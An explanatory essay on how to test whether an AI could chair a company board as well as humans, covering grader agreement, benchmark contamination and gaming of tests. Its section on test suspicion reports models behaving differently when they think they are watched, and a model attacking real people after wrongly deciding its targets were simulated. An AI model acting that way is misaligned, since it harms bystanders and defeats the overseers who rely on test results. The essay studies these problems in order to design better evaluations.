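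The auditors will disagree, as human judges generally do. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a British clinical exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking guide but showed almost no reliable agreement. Individual graders were also inconsistent when they marked the same work twice.

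Agreement can also look better than it is. If each auditor reports a breach in 10% of meetings, they will agree about 82% of the time by luck, mostly because both of them usually find nothing. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

If the auditors agree on 85% of meetings, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both auditors would have reported a breach in only one in seven of the meetings where at least one did. Two AI judges in Kelly and colleagues' study agreed on the cause of 84% of wrong answers, but their κ was 0.81 because they had many causes to choose from and would seldom have agreed by chance.

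Auditors should agree more often if the designer gives them narrow questions. "Did the chair tell any director that another had agreed when she hadn't?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was the chair honest?" A third auditor can settle the remaining disagreements, and the evaluators should publish how many there were.

Once the designer publishes the test, AI companies can train for it. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to the questions while developing its o3 model. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason. The designer of the board test could publish the rules and a few sample cases, keep the rest secret and use each case only once.

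An AI can learn the pattern behind the cases even if the cases themselves are kept secret. If every case has six hidden reasons, it can learn to ask each director what they know that the others don't, and to keep asking until it has six answers. That is good chairing when directors are hiding something, but it wastes time when they aren't. Some cases should therefore have nothing to uncover, so that a quick vote is the right choice.

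A company can also keep trying until it gets lucky. The test has a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is really 10 points worse than the human chairs. If a company enters 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Companies should have to register every attempt beforehand and publish the failures.

Finally, the same behaviour can mean different things in different cultures. A chair who invites a junior director to contradict the founder may be doing her job well in one country and humiliating them both in another. Where directors settle disagreements privately before the meeting, an open argument may mean the chair has failed, and a silent, unanimous vote may follow weeks of careful work. Translating the case into another language doesn't remove these differences. A depression questionnaire has a similar problem if patients tend to describe low mood in one country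 and tiredness or pain in another.

Local board chairs could rewrite the cases for their own country and serve as the comparison group. The AI would then have to match people who know the local rules. The results would support a claim only about boards in that country, so a company that wanted to make a broader claim would have to run the test in other countries too.

### An AI that suspects a test

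Human chairs know when somebody is testing them, and they presumably behave better for it. AI systems also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before their release, described its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

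A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion affected what the model did. It connected the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how similarly a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested.

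Suspicion matters less when a test measures ability. A model can't produce a correct mathematical proof just by guessing that an examiner will read it, so a good score shows that it can do the task. But it can be honest for two hours because it guesses that auditors will read the transcript, and then lie to a director the following month. A good score for conduct therefore shows only how the model behaves when it may think it is being watched.

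Bad conduct is more informative. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that rule, if an AI chair lied to a director, the lie would count against it even if it believed she was an actor.

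XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting the test.

More realistic tests help. In a simulated workplace that AISI built for a coding agent, models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in an earlier tool. The designer of the board test could also measure the effect of suspicion by telling the AI before only half of its meetings that auditors will score its conduct. If auditors found lies in 1% of the meetings with the warning and 4% of those without it, 4% would be the better guide to the AI's behaviour in a real company, though it might still be too low. Reading the AI's written reasoning might reveal more, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in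 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### A test that nobody can rehearse

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes to stop fixing the tasks in advance. In his Turing-AGI Test, the candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, works at a computer with a web browser, Zoom and other software. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about beforehand. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback from the judge. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

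Ng wants to avoid two faults of older tests. Developers tune their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and the original Turing test rewards fooling people. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, imitating human typing errors helped a program.

A judge could adapt Ng's test to chairing a board. On Monday the candidate studies a housing charity's papers, and on Tuesday it sits in on a meeting. On Wednesday, just after the treasurer resigns, the chair falls ill and the candidate has to take over. It would be hard for a company to train its AI for this test without making it better at chairing in general.

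However, results are hard to compare because one judge's three-day task may be much easier than another's. If two companies' systems face different judges, nobody can say which did better. Giving each judge's task to both an AI and a human helps because both face the same difficulties. But each task is a surprise only once, and several days of skilled work are expensive. If an AI matched the human on 20 of 30 judges' tasks, its success rate would be 67%, with a margin of error of 17 points. A few days are also too short to find out whether a patient stays well or a shared house calms down.

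The two kinds of test work better together. The fixed specification makes results comparable across companies and years, and a handful of surprise tasks would show whether a good result depends on preparation. If an AI matches human chairs on the fixed cases but falls far behind them on the surprise tasks, its makers probably trained it for the test.

### Whether to keep the term

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that people disagree more about a definition as they get closer to achieving what it describes. He therefore doesn't think these difficulties show that "human-level" and "AGI" were never clear enough to test.

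The chatbots of 2015 fell short of every definition of AGI, but the choice of definition matters more as systems get closer. Similarly, everyone agrees that a traveller 500 kilometres from London hasn't arrived, but they may disagree once she reaches the outer suburbs, because some mean the historic centre and others mean everything inside the ring road. London still exists even though people draw its boundary differently. Mollick now calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers most intellectual work at a computer but leaves out dealing with other people. Someone who thinks that dealing with other people is half of human intelligence will put the boundary somewhere else.

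Irving's argument answers an objection but doesn't prove that the target is real, because people would also disagree about a meaningless term. Checking whether the rival definitions rank systems in the same order would help. If each new generation of models satisfies more definitions than the last, the definitions probably have something in common.

Others see little use in the term. Some experts in Science News' article consider it mostly marketing. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said the goal is too poorly defined to recognise reliably. Ben Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, said of current models: "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent." On this view, a system's abilities and its cost per task matter more.

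Dropping the term "AGI" would change very little in the board test, because the specification would still make sense if the result were only that an AI can or can't chair a board. But the term affects what people do. Ng has met school students who avoid whole fields of study because they expect AGI to make them pointless, and chief executives who choose investments on the same assumption. If researchers stopped using the term, the people who sell AI would probably keep using it, but reporters could ask them which system, task, humans and pass mark they mean.
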